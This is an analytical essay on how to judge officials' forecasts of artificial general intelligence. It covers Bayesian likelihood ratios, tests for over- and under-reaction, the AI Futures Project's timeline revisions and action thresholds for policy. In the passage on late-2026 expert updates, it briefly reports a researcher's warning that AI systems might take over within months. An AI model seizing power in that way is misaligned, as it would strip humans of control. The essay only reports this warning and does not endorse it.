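Experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so a thousand of them may provide far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong version of this objection to Cotra's report, arguing that people always place AGI about 30 years ahead, whatever the evidence, and would still do so two years before it arrived. Scott Alexander recounts the argument in his review *Biological Anchors* (2022).

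The surveys don't fit that pattern well. The expected date stayed at about 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but it would have moved six years later if researchers always gave the same number of years. Individual answers also varied more than they would have if people were simply copying each other. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

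Officials and informed contemporaries could still have made the same mistake. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, researchers estimated that it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems solved one in 2026. Grace and colleagues had warned that their respondents were experts in AI but had no special skill at forecasting.

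An official who made the same mistake as the experts would get an average score for relative foresight. That seems fair because the comparison shows whether officials did worse than other informed people, not whether anyone was right.

The surveys also show that expert opinion varied widely. An American official who consulted only researchers educated in North America would have heard much later dates than one who asked more widely. Failing to seek other opinions is a fault under Ikani and colleagues' criterion of openness, even if the official reported the local consensus accurately.

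### Choosing the contemporary who looks right

Comparing officials with contemporaries can reintroduce hindsight bias if the reviewer chooses the contemporaries after seeing what happened. Of the thousands of people who wrote about AI in 2020, some were bound to make forecasts that look excellent now. Almost any official will seem foolish compared with whoever made the best of those forecasts.

The arguments over Cotra's report show how tempting this is. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the report's median of about 2050 now seems much too late. Cotra was close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computing would become cheaper. But she badly underestimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed, assuming an improvement of about 30 percent a year when the later estimate was 200 percent. Correcting the growth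 rates in an updated version of her model moves its AGI forecast to about 2030.

Even if a reviewer thinks officials should have listened to Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner, an official in 2020 had no way to know which part of his argument would hold up. Yudkowsky distrusted Cotra's whole method and thought some new approach might make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander sees no sign of such a shift so far, but he still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AGI would come before 2050 if either existing methods succeeded quickly or researchers found better ones.

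The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist more plausibly found the weak point, which was that Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image recognition. Cotra herself had said that she spent the least time on that part. A careful reader could therefore have treated her dates as very uncertain without knowing whether they would prove too early or too late.

A reviewer should choose the comparison group by a rule that doesn't depend on what its members predicted, such as including everyone who answered a particular survey or every adviser who attended a particular meeting. Otherwise, the reviewer may select people because they turned out to be right. The group should also have had similar information to the official. Staff at an AI company who had seen an unreleased model are a poor comparison for an official who hadn't, unless the company had briefed the official.

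A lone forecaster who looks right today can still be useful evidence of what it was possible to believe. If one respondent in ten expected AGI within 15 years, an official should have given that view some weight, though not treated it as the likeliest outcome. Suppose that tenth of the respondents put the chance at 60 percent and the rest put it at 5 percent. An official who trusted them all equally would have said

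$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.105,$$

or about 10 percent. An official who said 10 percent would have listened to the minority, and the minority would still look far more impressive if AGI then arrived.

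## Testing whether a forecast moved too slowly or too far

An official whose 2016 forecast matched those of informed contemporaries could still have gone wrong by never changing it, or by doubling it after every impressive demonstration. To test for these mistakes, a reviewer compares the size of each update with what the new evidence warranted when it arrived. Updating too little is under-reaction, and updating too much is over-reaction.

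### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the right size for an update. It is simplest in odds, where a 10 percent chance is 1 to 9:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an official gives AGI by 2036 a 10 percent chance, and a new model then passes a difficult test. The official thinks a model had a 60 percent chance of passing by now if AGI is coming by 2036, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so

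$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Odds of 1 to 3 are a 25 percent chance. An official who stayed at 10 percent would have under-reacted, and one who jumped to 50 percent would have over-reacted, because that jump requires a likelihood ratio of 9 and the evidence supported a ratio of only 3.

The calculation also works backwards, since dividing the new odds by the old odds gives the likelihood ratio that an update implies. A forecaster who moves from 10 to 12 percent implies a ratio of about 1.2, and so is treating the evidence as very weak.

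The reviewer first decides what range of likelihood ratios a reasonable person could have assigned to the evidence when it arrived, then works out the ratio implied by the official's update. The official under-reacted if that ratio is closer to 1 than anything in the range, and over-reacted if it is further from 1 than anything in the range. The same test applies to evidence against AGI, which has a ratio below 1.

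### Reasonable people can disagree about the ratio

People usually disagree about how likely a model was to pass a test if AGI is still far away, and seldom about whether it passed. In 2020, someone who believed that predicting text well enough leads to general ability could have given GPT-3 a ratio of 5. A sceptic who expected language models to learn some arithmetic and then stall might have given it 1.5. The table shows the forecast each ratio gives from three starting points, which cover the plausible readings of "very unlikely".

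| Forecast before the evidence | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 36% |
| 15% | 21% | 35% | 47% |

If a reasonable likelihood ratio for the evidence is between 1.5 and 5, an official who started at 10 percent could have moved to anywhere from 14 to 36 percent. An official who stayed at 10 is only four points below that range, which is too little to support much of a complaint. The case that the official was late gets stronger as more independent evidence arrives. After three independent results, each with a ratio of at least 1.5, the lowest defensible forecast is 27 percent, and an official who still says 10 is clearly late.

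The top row shows why a reviewer should judge the update separately from the starting point. An official who went from 2 to 6 percent responded correctly to a ratio of 3, even though 6 percent looks complacent to someone who started at 15 percent. A comparison with informed contemporaries will show whether 2 percent was an unreasonable starting point.

Updates that contemporaries recorded can also help set the range. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists past forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of that forecasting group. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI by 2036 a little more than a 10 percent chance. In July 2022 he raised that to about 20 percent, after AI had done much better than he and other forecasters expected on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. That implies a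 ratio of roughly 2.25 between his new odds and his old ones. One forecaster's update isn't enough to set the standard, but ten or twenty like it would give a reviewer a range formed without hindsight.

### Counting one result five times

An official may read about a result in the original paper, a newspaper, a company briefing, a diplomatic cable and a think tank report. Treating these as five independent results, each with a ratio of 3, gives

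$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3^5 = 27,$$

or 96 percent. The result itself justified only 25 percent. The official has over-reacted by double counting, though each step looked reasonable.

Repeated reports are some evidence, since they make it less likely that the first was a mistake. To weigh a repeat, the reviewer compares how likely it was, given the first report, if AGI is near and if it is not. Newspapers will cover a striking result in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. If each of the four repeats has a ratio of 1.1, the forecast should end at about 33 percent.

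In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people correct for overlap between their sources. Participants estimated an unknown number from several messages. In one version of the task, the messages all drew partly on the same signal, and participants had enough information to allow for that. Many took the messages at face value, so their estimates moved too far towards the shared signal.

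Double counting can just as easily produce excessive doubt, for example when a forecaster treats ten articles about the same missed deadline for self-driving cars as evidence of ten missed deadlines.

### A rational forecaster's next revision is unpredictable

A reviewer who has a series of forecasts can look for mistakes without settling the ratio for each piece of evidence. If officials know they will raise their forecast next month, they have a reason to raise it today. A rational forecaster should therefore not expect the next revision to be up or down on average.

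This means that good news failing to arrive is itself bad news. In August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Progress turned out perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate on one measure, without any very large jump. Suppose someone had given AGI by some date a 25 percent chance. They thought a large jump in 2025 had a 40 percent chance if AGI was coming by then and a 10 percent chance otherwise. A jump would take them to 57 percent, and no jump would take them down to 18. The overall chance of a jump was 17.5 percent, and

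$$0.175 \times 0.57 + 0.825 \times 0.18 \approx 0.25.$$

The possible revisions average out to no change, so an official who would have raised the forecast after a jump must lower it a little if no jump occurs.

William Nordhaus tested in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) whether earlier revisions to forecasts of the same event predicted later ones. Forecasters tended to follow one revision with another in the same direction, which suggests that they absorbed news too slowly.

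Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared each revision with the error that remained after it:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{forecast} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{latest revision}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the revisions were about the right size on average. A positive $\beta$ means forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative one means they overshot. For American professional forecasts of inflation, $\beta$ was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to be 1.2 points above the new forecast.

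Those were averages over many forecasters. An average can move too slowly even if each forecaster updates correctly on the news they have seen, because they see different news. A government's forecast is often a compromise between agencies, so it may lag behind the evidence because the agencies are slow to share information, even if nobody in them is stubborn.

A steady drift in an AI forecast can also be perfectly rational. Suppose that in 2026 an official gives AGI by 2036 a 10 percent chance, spread evenly over the ten years. If five years pass without AGI and without other news, the chance that it arrives in the remaining five is

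$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.053.$$

The forecast should fall slightly and predictably each year that AGI doesn't arrive. The small chance of a jump to 100 percent balances these declines. An official who still says "10 percent by 2036" in 2031 has in effect become more optimistic about the pace of AI.

### Movement should match the uncertainty it removes

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, worked out how much a rational person's beliefs should move in total. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as the probability multiplied by one minus itself:

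$$m = \sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2, \qquad u_t = p_t(1 - p_t).$$

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once everyone knows the outcome, no uncertainty remains, so expected movement over the whole period equals the uncertainty at the start.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, a movement of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, a movement of $0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125$. The average of the two movements is 0.1875, which equals $0.25 \times 0.75$.

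Consistently higher movement suggests that people over-react to news or forget how unlikely the event looked at the start, while lower movement suggests that they under-react or stick to their first view. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent too much movement on average. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by close to the rational amount, once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

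Now take an official whose forecast for AGI goes from 10 percent to 25, 20 and 50, and then to 100 when AGI arrives. The movement is

$$0.15^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.50^2 = 0.365,$$

and the initial uncertainty was only $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The official moved four times as much as a rational forecaster would on average.

But this path can't show that a forecaster updated irrationally. A rational forecaster who says 10 percent and learns nothing more until the outcome is known will jump to 100 percent one time in ten, a movement of 0.81. The other nine times the forecast falls to zero, a movement of 0.01, so the average is 0.09, as it should be. Anyone who gives a low probability to something that then happens will show a lot of movement, so choosing a path because it ended in AGI builds the outcome into the test. Since movement is never negative and averages 0.09, a rational forecaster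 can reach 0.365 at most about 25 percent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a path starting at 10 percent would need a movement above 1.64 before a reviewer could reject rational updating at the usual 5 percent level.

It is even harder to show that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of very small movements is not enough, because the forecaster may have received only a little news at a time. A forecaster who misses or ignores some of the evidence also passes the test, since their beliefs look the same as those of a rational person who never saw it. The test is therefore much better suited to checking whether officials believed hype than whether they were late. To show lateness, a reviewer has to go back to particular evidence and judge what likelihood ratio it warranted.

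A longer record would help. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin use their main test only when total movement is at least 3. If every question began at 10 percent, reaching that total would take about 33 resolved questions. No government has published that many numerical forecasts about AGI.

Translating words into numbers also adds error that counts as movement. If a reviewer's readings of phrases such as "very unlikely" are typically off by five percentage points, random error adds about $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ to the movement at each revision. Over four revisions this adds 0.02, more than a fifth of the 0.09 that a rational forecaster starting at 10 percent should show. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) demonstrates a similar distortion in a test that relates each update to the belief before it. A reading that is too high by chance tends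 to be followed by a lower one, so a rational forecaster can appear to overreact.

### When people react too little or too much

Laboratory experiments suggest that the same person can make both mistakes. Cade Massey and George Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed people a sequence of red and blue balls and asked how likely it was that the source had switched from mostly red to mostly blue. Participants tended to over-react when switches were rare and the colours were weak evidence of the source, and to under-react when switches were common and the colours were strong evidence. Massey and Wu concluded that people focus on the signal and give too little attention to the system producing it.

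If a switch has a 2 percent chance and a blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, one blue ball should raise the forecast to 3 percent. If the chance is 20 percent and the ratio is 9, one blue ball should raise it to 69 percent. Someone who says 30 percent in both cases has moved much too far in the first and not nearly far enough in the second.

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found much the same pattern in experiments and in betting and financial markets. They think people usually know which way to update but are unsure how far, and so treat weak and strong evidence too much alike. In the markets, the researchers couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the question was settled as a proxy.

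Most news about a distant event such as AGI is weak evidence. Five demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should raise an official's forecast from 10 to 15 percent, but treating each ratio as 1.5 would raise it to 46 percent. A rare strong result with a ratio of 10 should raise the forecast from 10 to 53 percent, but treating the ratio as 3 would raise it only to 25 percent. If officials behave like the people in these studies, a ministry could overreact to company demonstrations and still respond too slowly to something like GPT-3. The findings may not carry over to ministries, because the studies tested students guessing about coloured balls and officials have colleagues who can correct them. They still give a reviewer a reason to check for both mistakes in the same office.

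### A median year is not a probability

AI forecasters often give a median arrival year, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. None of the tests above works on median years, so the reviewer first has to convert each one into the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date.

Kokotajlo's early forecasts show how much difference the conversion makes. In 2018 he gave machines a 30 percent chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised this to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project estimates that his median forecast moved from about 2070 to about 2050. Going from 30 to 40 percent implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, even though a 20-year shift in the median sounds like a dramatic change of mind.

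The same shift in the median can also mean different things for different forecasters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead (2026) gave the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an "automated coder". An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last column below assumes that probability rises in a straight line between their dates.

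| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 69% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 50% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 35% |

Suppose Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved all their dates six months later. Kokotajlo's chance of an automated coder by November 2027 would fall from 50 to 26 percent. Lifland's chance by January 2030 would fall only from 50 to 42 percent, because his forecast covers a much wider span of years. Both changes would appear in a headline as the same six-month delay.

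Augenblick and Rabin prove a more general version of the problem. When someone reports only an expected value, such as an expected inflation rate, then for any sequence of revisions, some rational process could produce it with high probability. Probabilities avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1, which gives their movements a scale, but arrival years have no such limit. The movement test can still work if the forecaster publishes a probability for each possible period of arrival, because movement and uncertainty then balance when summed over all the periods.

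Forecasters may also report the mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the forecasters' most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested thinking of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with dates from the new model and reported that the forecasters had pushed back their AGI forecast. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but that comparison could not show by how much.

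### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The project's record is useful for practising these tests because its members published dated forecasts, with reasons, while the question was open. By AGI they now mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than the White House's comparison with "a person". The April 2026 row applies a shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

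| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later throughout 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Each revision in 2025 seemed to predict the next, which could indicate under-reaction. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only a handful of revisions, they all concern one event, and part of the drift is to be expected as months pass without AGI. The reversal in 2026 is also evidence against the suspicion that the group only updates in one direction.

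The reasons for the changes are more informative than the dates. Early in 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved closer together, partly because of the same modelling work. Kokotajlo moved his later mainly because of an argument that Lifland had developed with Nikola Jurkovic, while Lifland moved his earlier after seeing the predictions of models built on such arguments. Evidence for about 2029 should lead someone who forecast 2027 to move later and someone who forecast 2032 to move earlier, so neither change shows that the other was a mistake.

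In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to 2033, partly because of corrections to errors in the group's model. Such corrections bear on the quality of the earlier forecast, but they are not responses to new evidence, so a reviewer should exclude them when testing for under-reaction.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons for moving their forecast earlier. Three involved the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. METR had revised its method, new models had continued the fast trend, and the group had reanalysed the data and shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Treating these as separate evidence would be double counting. The group's model avoids some of that risk by combining them into one doubling time. The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's own judgement, as he was so impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut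 the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

By August 2026 the group had three ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, based on task length, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed, and the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The group had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

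Starting in August, the group also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its members had not been clear or consistent about this condition before, so any change between the April and August forecasts could partly reflect it.

The members also check their forecasts against nearer-term events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

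### November 2026: a large update

In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, according to Olle Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026).

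Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance for that month. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 percent, meaning roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

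Whether this was an over-reaction depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If Kokotajlo's probability of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 rose from 50 to 80 percent, the implied ratio is 4, and if it rose to 90 percent, 9. Surprise alone doesn't justify either figure, because an observation that was equally unlikely on every view doesn't change the odds.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were updating too quickly. He offered other explanations for the acceleration, above all that Anthropic had probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. He also doubted the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its advanced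 AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of an older one, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

Here is how much such doubts could matter. Suppose a real AI-driven speed-up of this size by now had a 50 percent chance if superhuman AI researchers are coming before 2029 and a 5 percent chance if they aren't. A perfectly reliable report of one would have a ratio of 10, enough to move someone from 50 to 91 percent. Now suppose that when there is no such speed-up, other causes would still produce a similar report 20 percent of the time. The ratio becomes

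$$\frac{0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.20}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.60}{0.24} = 2.5,$$

and the forecast should rise only to 71 percent. Two careful people could accept every number in METR's report and still end up 20 points apart.

The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. Tadepalli pointed out that METR measured progress in automating AI research. Someone who thinks AGI must wait for slow data collection in other fields can fully accept METR's measurements and barely change their AGI forecast.

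Evidence in the other direction appeared in the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's task lengths with the work that AI was completing inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured. A forecaster who updated heavily on METR's report but not at all on these figures would need to explain why.

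A sudden, large update can also be a late correction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were going too far, but thought that many were correcting an earlier failure to update on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Benjamin Todd (2026) offers some support for this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. A reviewer who looks only at the size of the November update can't tell whether forecasters were over-reacting or catching up. The reviewer has to compare the new forecast with everything known by then, including the evidence that the forecaster had neglected.

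### What the experts had said before

On 19 November, Defense One reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, under a headline that quoted the admission "I was seriously wrong" (Croxton 2026). It is impossible to judge how wrong anyone was without their earlier forecast, so an official can't treat such an admission alone as proof that the experts were badly late. Several prominent people who revised their views that month did have earlier forecasts on record.

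In August, only three months before his update, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An arrival in 2027 would easily fit that forecast, so his update, though large, doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. In his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel gave a 50 percent chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Superintelligence should include that ability, so the probability he gives that ability by 2032 must have risen above 50 percent, but we can't tell from these statements whether it is now 60 or 90.

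Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, is harder to assess. In an October 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, and 40 percent by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's energy. In November 2026 he warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. An AI could seize power without being able to build a Dyson sphere, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the two statements.

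All three had treated very fast progress as a serious possibility before they changed their minds. An official who told ministers in 2025 that superintelligence was impossible before 2030 would have had far more to correct than any of them.

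## What a policymaker could have justified doing

A government can't decide what to do from a forecast alone, even one that changes exactly as the evidence warrants. A minister who gives AGI by 2036 a 5 percent chance may have good reason to pay for a small team that follows AI research, and one who gives it 60 percent may still be right to refuse a ban on powerful computers. A reviewer should therefore judge officials' actions separately from their beliefs, by asking which measures had expected benefits that outweighed their drawbacks at a probability the evidence supported.

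### The action threshold

Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$ if a feared event happens. If the event has probability $p$, the measure averts $pL$ on average, so it is worth taking when

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The ratio $C/L$ is the action threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost. For example, the drawbridge operator in the flood experiment had a threshold of 10 percent. Here are two invented measures against a danger with a 10 percent chance of occurring.

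| | Small measure | Large measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Loss averted if the event happens | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Action threshold | 1% | 25% |
| Average loss averted at 10% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Worth taking at 10%? | Yes | No |

$L$ is only the part of the loss that the measure would prevent. If an event would do $100 billion of damage and a measure would prevent 1 percent of it, $L$ is $1 billion. Comparing a measure's cost with the total damage instead can make almost any measure seem justified.

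A mistaken forecast leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the official's probability and the one the evidence supported. When Holdren and Smith wrote "very unlikely" in 2016, they might have meant 2 percent or 15. Both figures are above the small measure's threshold and below the large one's, so for those decisions it doesn't matter which they meant. It would matter for a measure with a threshold of 8 percent. A critic who says that a poor forecast did harm should be able to name a measure whose threshold lay between the forecast and the probability the evidence supported.

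The American swine flu programme of 1976 illustrates the calculation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the 1918 flu, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. The threshold probability was therefore between 1.9 and 3.5 percent if vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, and between 3.9 and 6.9 percent if it would have prevented half. Scientists believed that no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so an official could easily have defended a probability above 7 percent.

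The epidemic never came. The vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in some people, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The programme cost about $224 million, counting lawsuits. Even at that cost, the threshold would have been only 3.2 to 5.7 percent if the vaccine prevented the whole loss. Hansen and Tickner count the programme as a false alarm, but they don't think it was obviously the wrong decision given what people knew.

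### Waiting, lead times and pilots

A measure that passes the threshold may still be worth postponing if the government can't undo it and better information is on the way. As *Metis AI* (2026) summarises, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to act differently later has value that a one-off comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Imagine a measure that costs $1 billion, which the government can't recover, and would avert $8 billion of damage from an event with a 15 percent chance. In billions of dollars, acting now is worth

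$$0.15 \times 8 - 1 = 0.2.$$

Now suppose that a study due in two years has a 25 percent chance of raising the probability to 45 percent, and a 75 percent chance of lowering it to 5 percent. A government that waits will pay for the measure only after the worrying result, so waiting is worth

$$0.25 \times (0.45 \times 8 - 1) = 0.65.$$

Waiting is better by $450 million. But if two years' delay would halve the damage the measure could avert, the value of waiting falls to $0.25 \times (0.45 \times 4 - 1) = 0.2$, the same as acting now. If delay would reduce it by more than half, the government should act at once.

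*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists are learning fast and the climate is changing slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action. AI in 2020 fit neither case neatly, because officials learned a lot from each new model, which was a reason to wait, but the technology they might want to influence was also changing every year. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends acting on incomplete information where harm could spread quickly, for instance by tightening safety standards after interim test results instead of waiting for the final ones.

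The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* says that American agencies rarely consider how hard a regulation would be to revoke, or what they might learn by postponing it. Draft federal guidance in 2023 suggested that kind of analysis only for some rules, such as those on exhaustible resources or endangered species.

Some measures take so long to prepare that waiting for a clear warning means giving them up. In 1976 a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. A few other members discussed this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some evidence for this. In 1957 the flu had arrived early, and health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. But with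 the vaccine in storage, the government could still have decided not to inject anyone, which would have spared people the side effects. According to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea. A reviewer can fairly criticise that omission without knowing that the epidemic didn't come.

Governments can also try something on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. A pilot teaches the company about its own operations, while waiting keeps its options open but teaches it nothing about them. The same reasoning applies to a ministry. Officials who had spent two years testing language models would have known far better how to set up a large testing laboratory than officials who had spent that time reading about them.

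### Were the right policies the same either way?

The National Science and Technology Council argued in 2016 that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified. It wanted the government to address existing security, privacy and safety risks and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

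If that was right, the council's forecast of AGI did little harm even if it was poor, because a better one would have led to the same decisions. The argument is easier to test with one more term. Let $B$ be the benefit a measure brings whether or not AGI arrives. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C - B}{L}.$$

When $B$ is at least as large as $C$, the measure is worth taking even if AGI is impossible. Several of the council's recommendations plausibly qualify. The council wanted agencies to recruit technical experts for senior discussions of regulation, and those experts would have been useful even if they had only helped with rules on drones and self-driving cars. It wanted the government to monitor AI in other countries, and companies to tell officials when important milestones were likely to be reached soon. It also thought repeated expert surveys and forecasting tournaments could be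 useful, and neither costs much.

The argument fails for measures that pay off mainly if AGI arrives. Suppose research on controlling machines more capable than people costs $50 million, has no other use and would avert $1 billion of damage if AGI arrives. Its threshold is a 5 percent chance of AGI, so a government that puts the chance at 10 percent should fund the research and one that puts it at 1 percent should not.

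Two governments that should choose the same kind of policy may still need different amounts of it. Suppose the first $10 million of safety research would avert $1 billion of damage and the next $40 million would avert another $500 million. The threshold probability is 1 percent for the first $10 million and 8 percent for the next $40 million. A government that puts the probability at 2 percent should spend $10 million, and one that puts it at 15 percent should spend $50 million. Both could say they "invest in research on longer-term capabilities", as the council recommended, though one spends five times as much.

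The council's argument was a reasonable rule of thumb in 2016, when governments had few AGI-specific measures ready to adopt. Officials still had reason to keep refining the forecast, because the phrase "near-to-medium term" implies that the two sets of policies would eventually diverge, and they needed a forecast to judge when.

### Measures open to officials around 2020

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic made the most detailed early proposal for what governments could do. They suggested that officials follow progress on standard benchmarks and read research papers to estimate how much computing power each result had taken. They also wanted governments to test AI systems already on sale, and to do much of this work in-house so that the civil service would gain people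 who understood the technology. They recommended starting with small pilot projects.

The American government had already shown that such testing was possible. In 2019 its National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without better monitoring, AI would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". But they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' private information. Under their scheme, officials would have learned a lot about published research but very little about a model a company kept secret.

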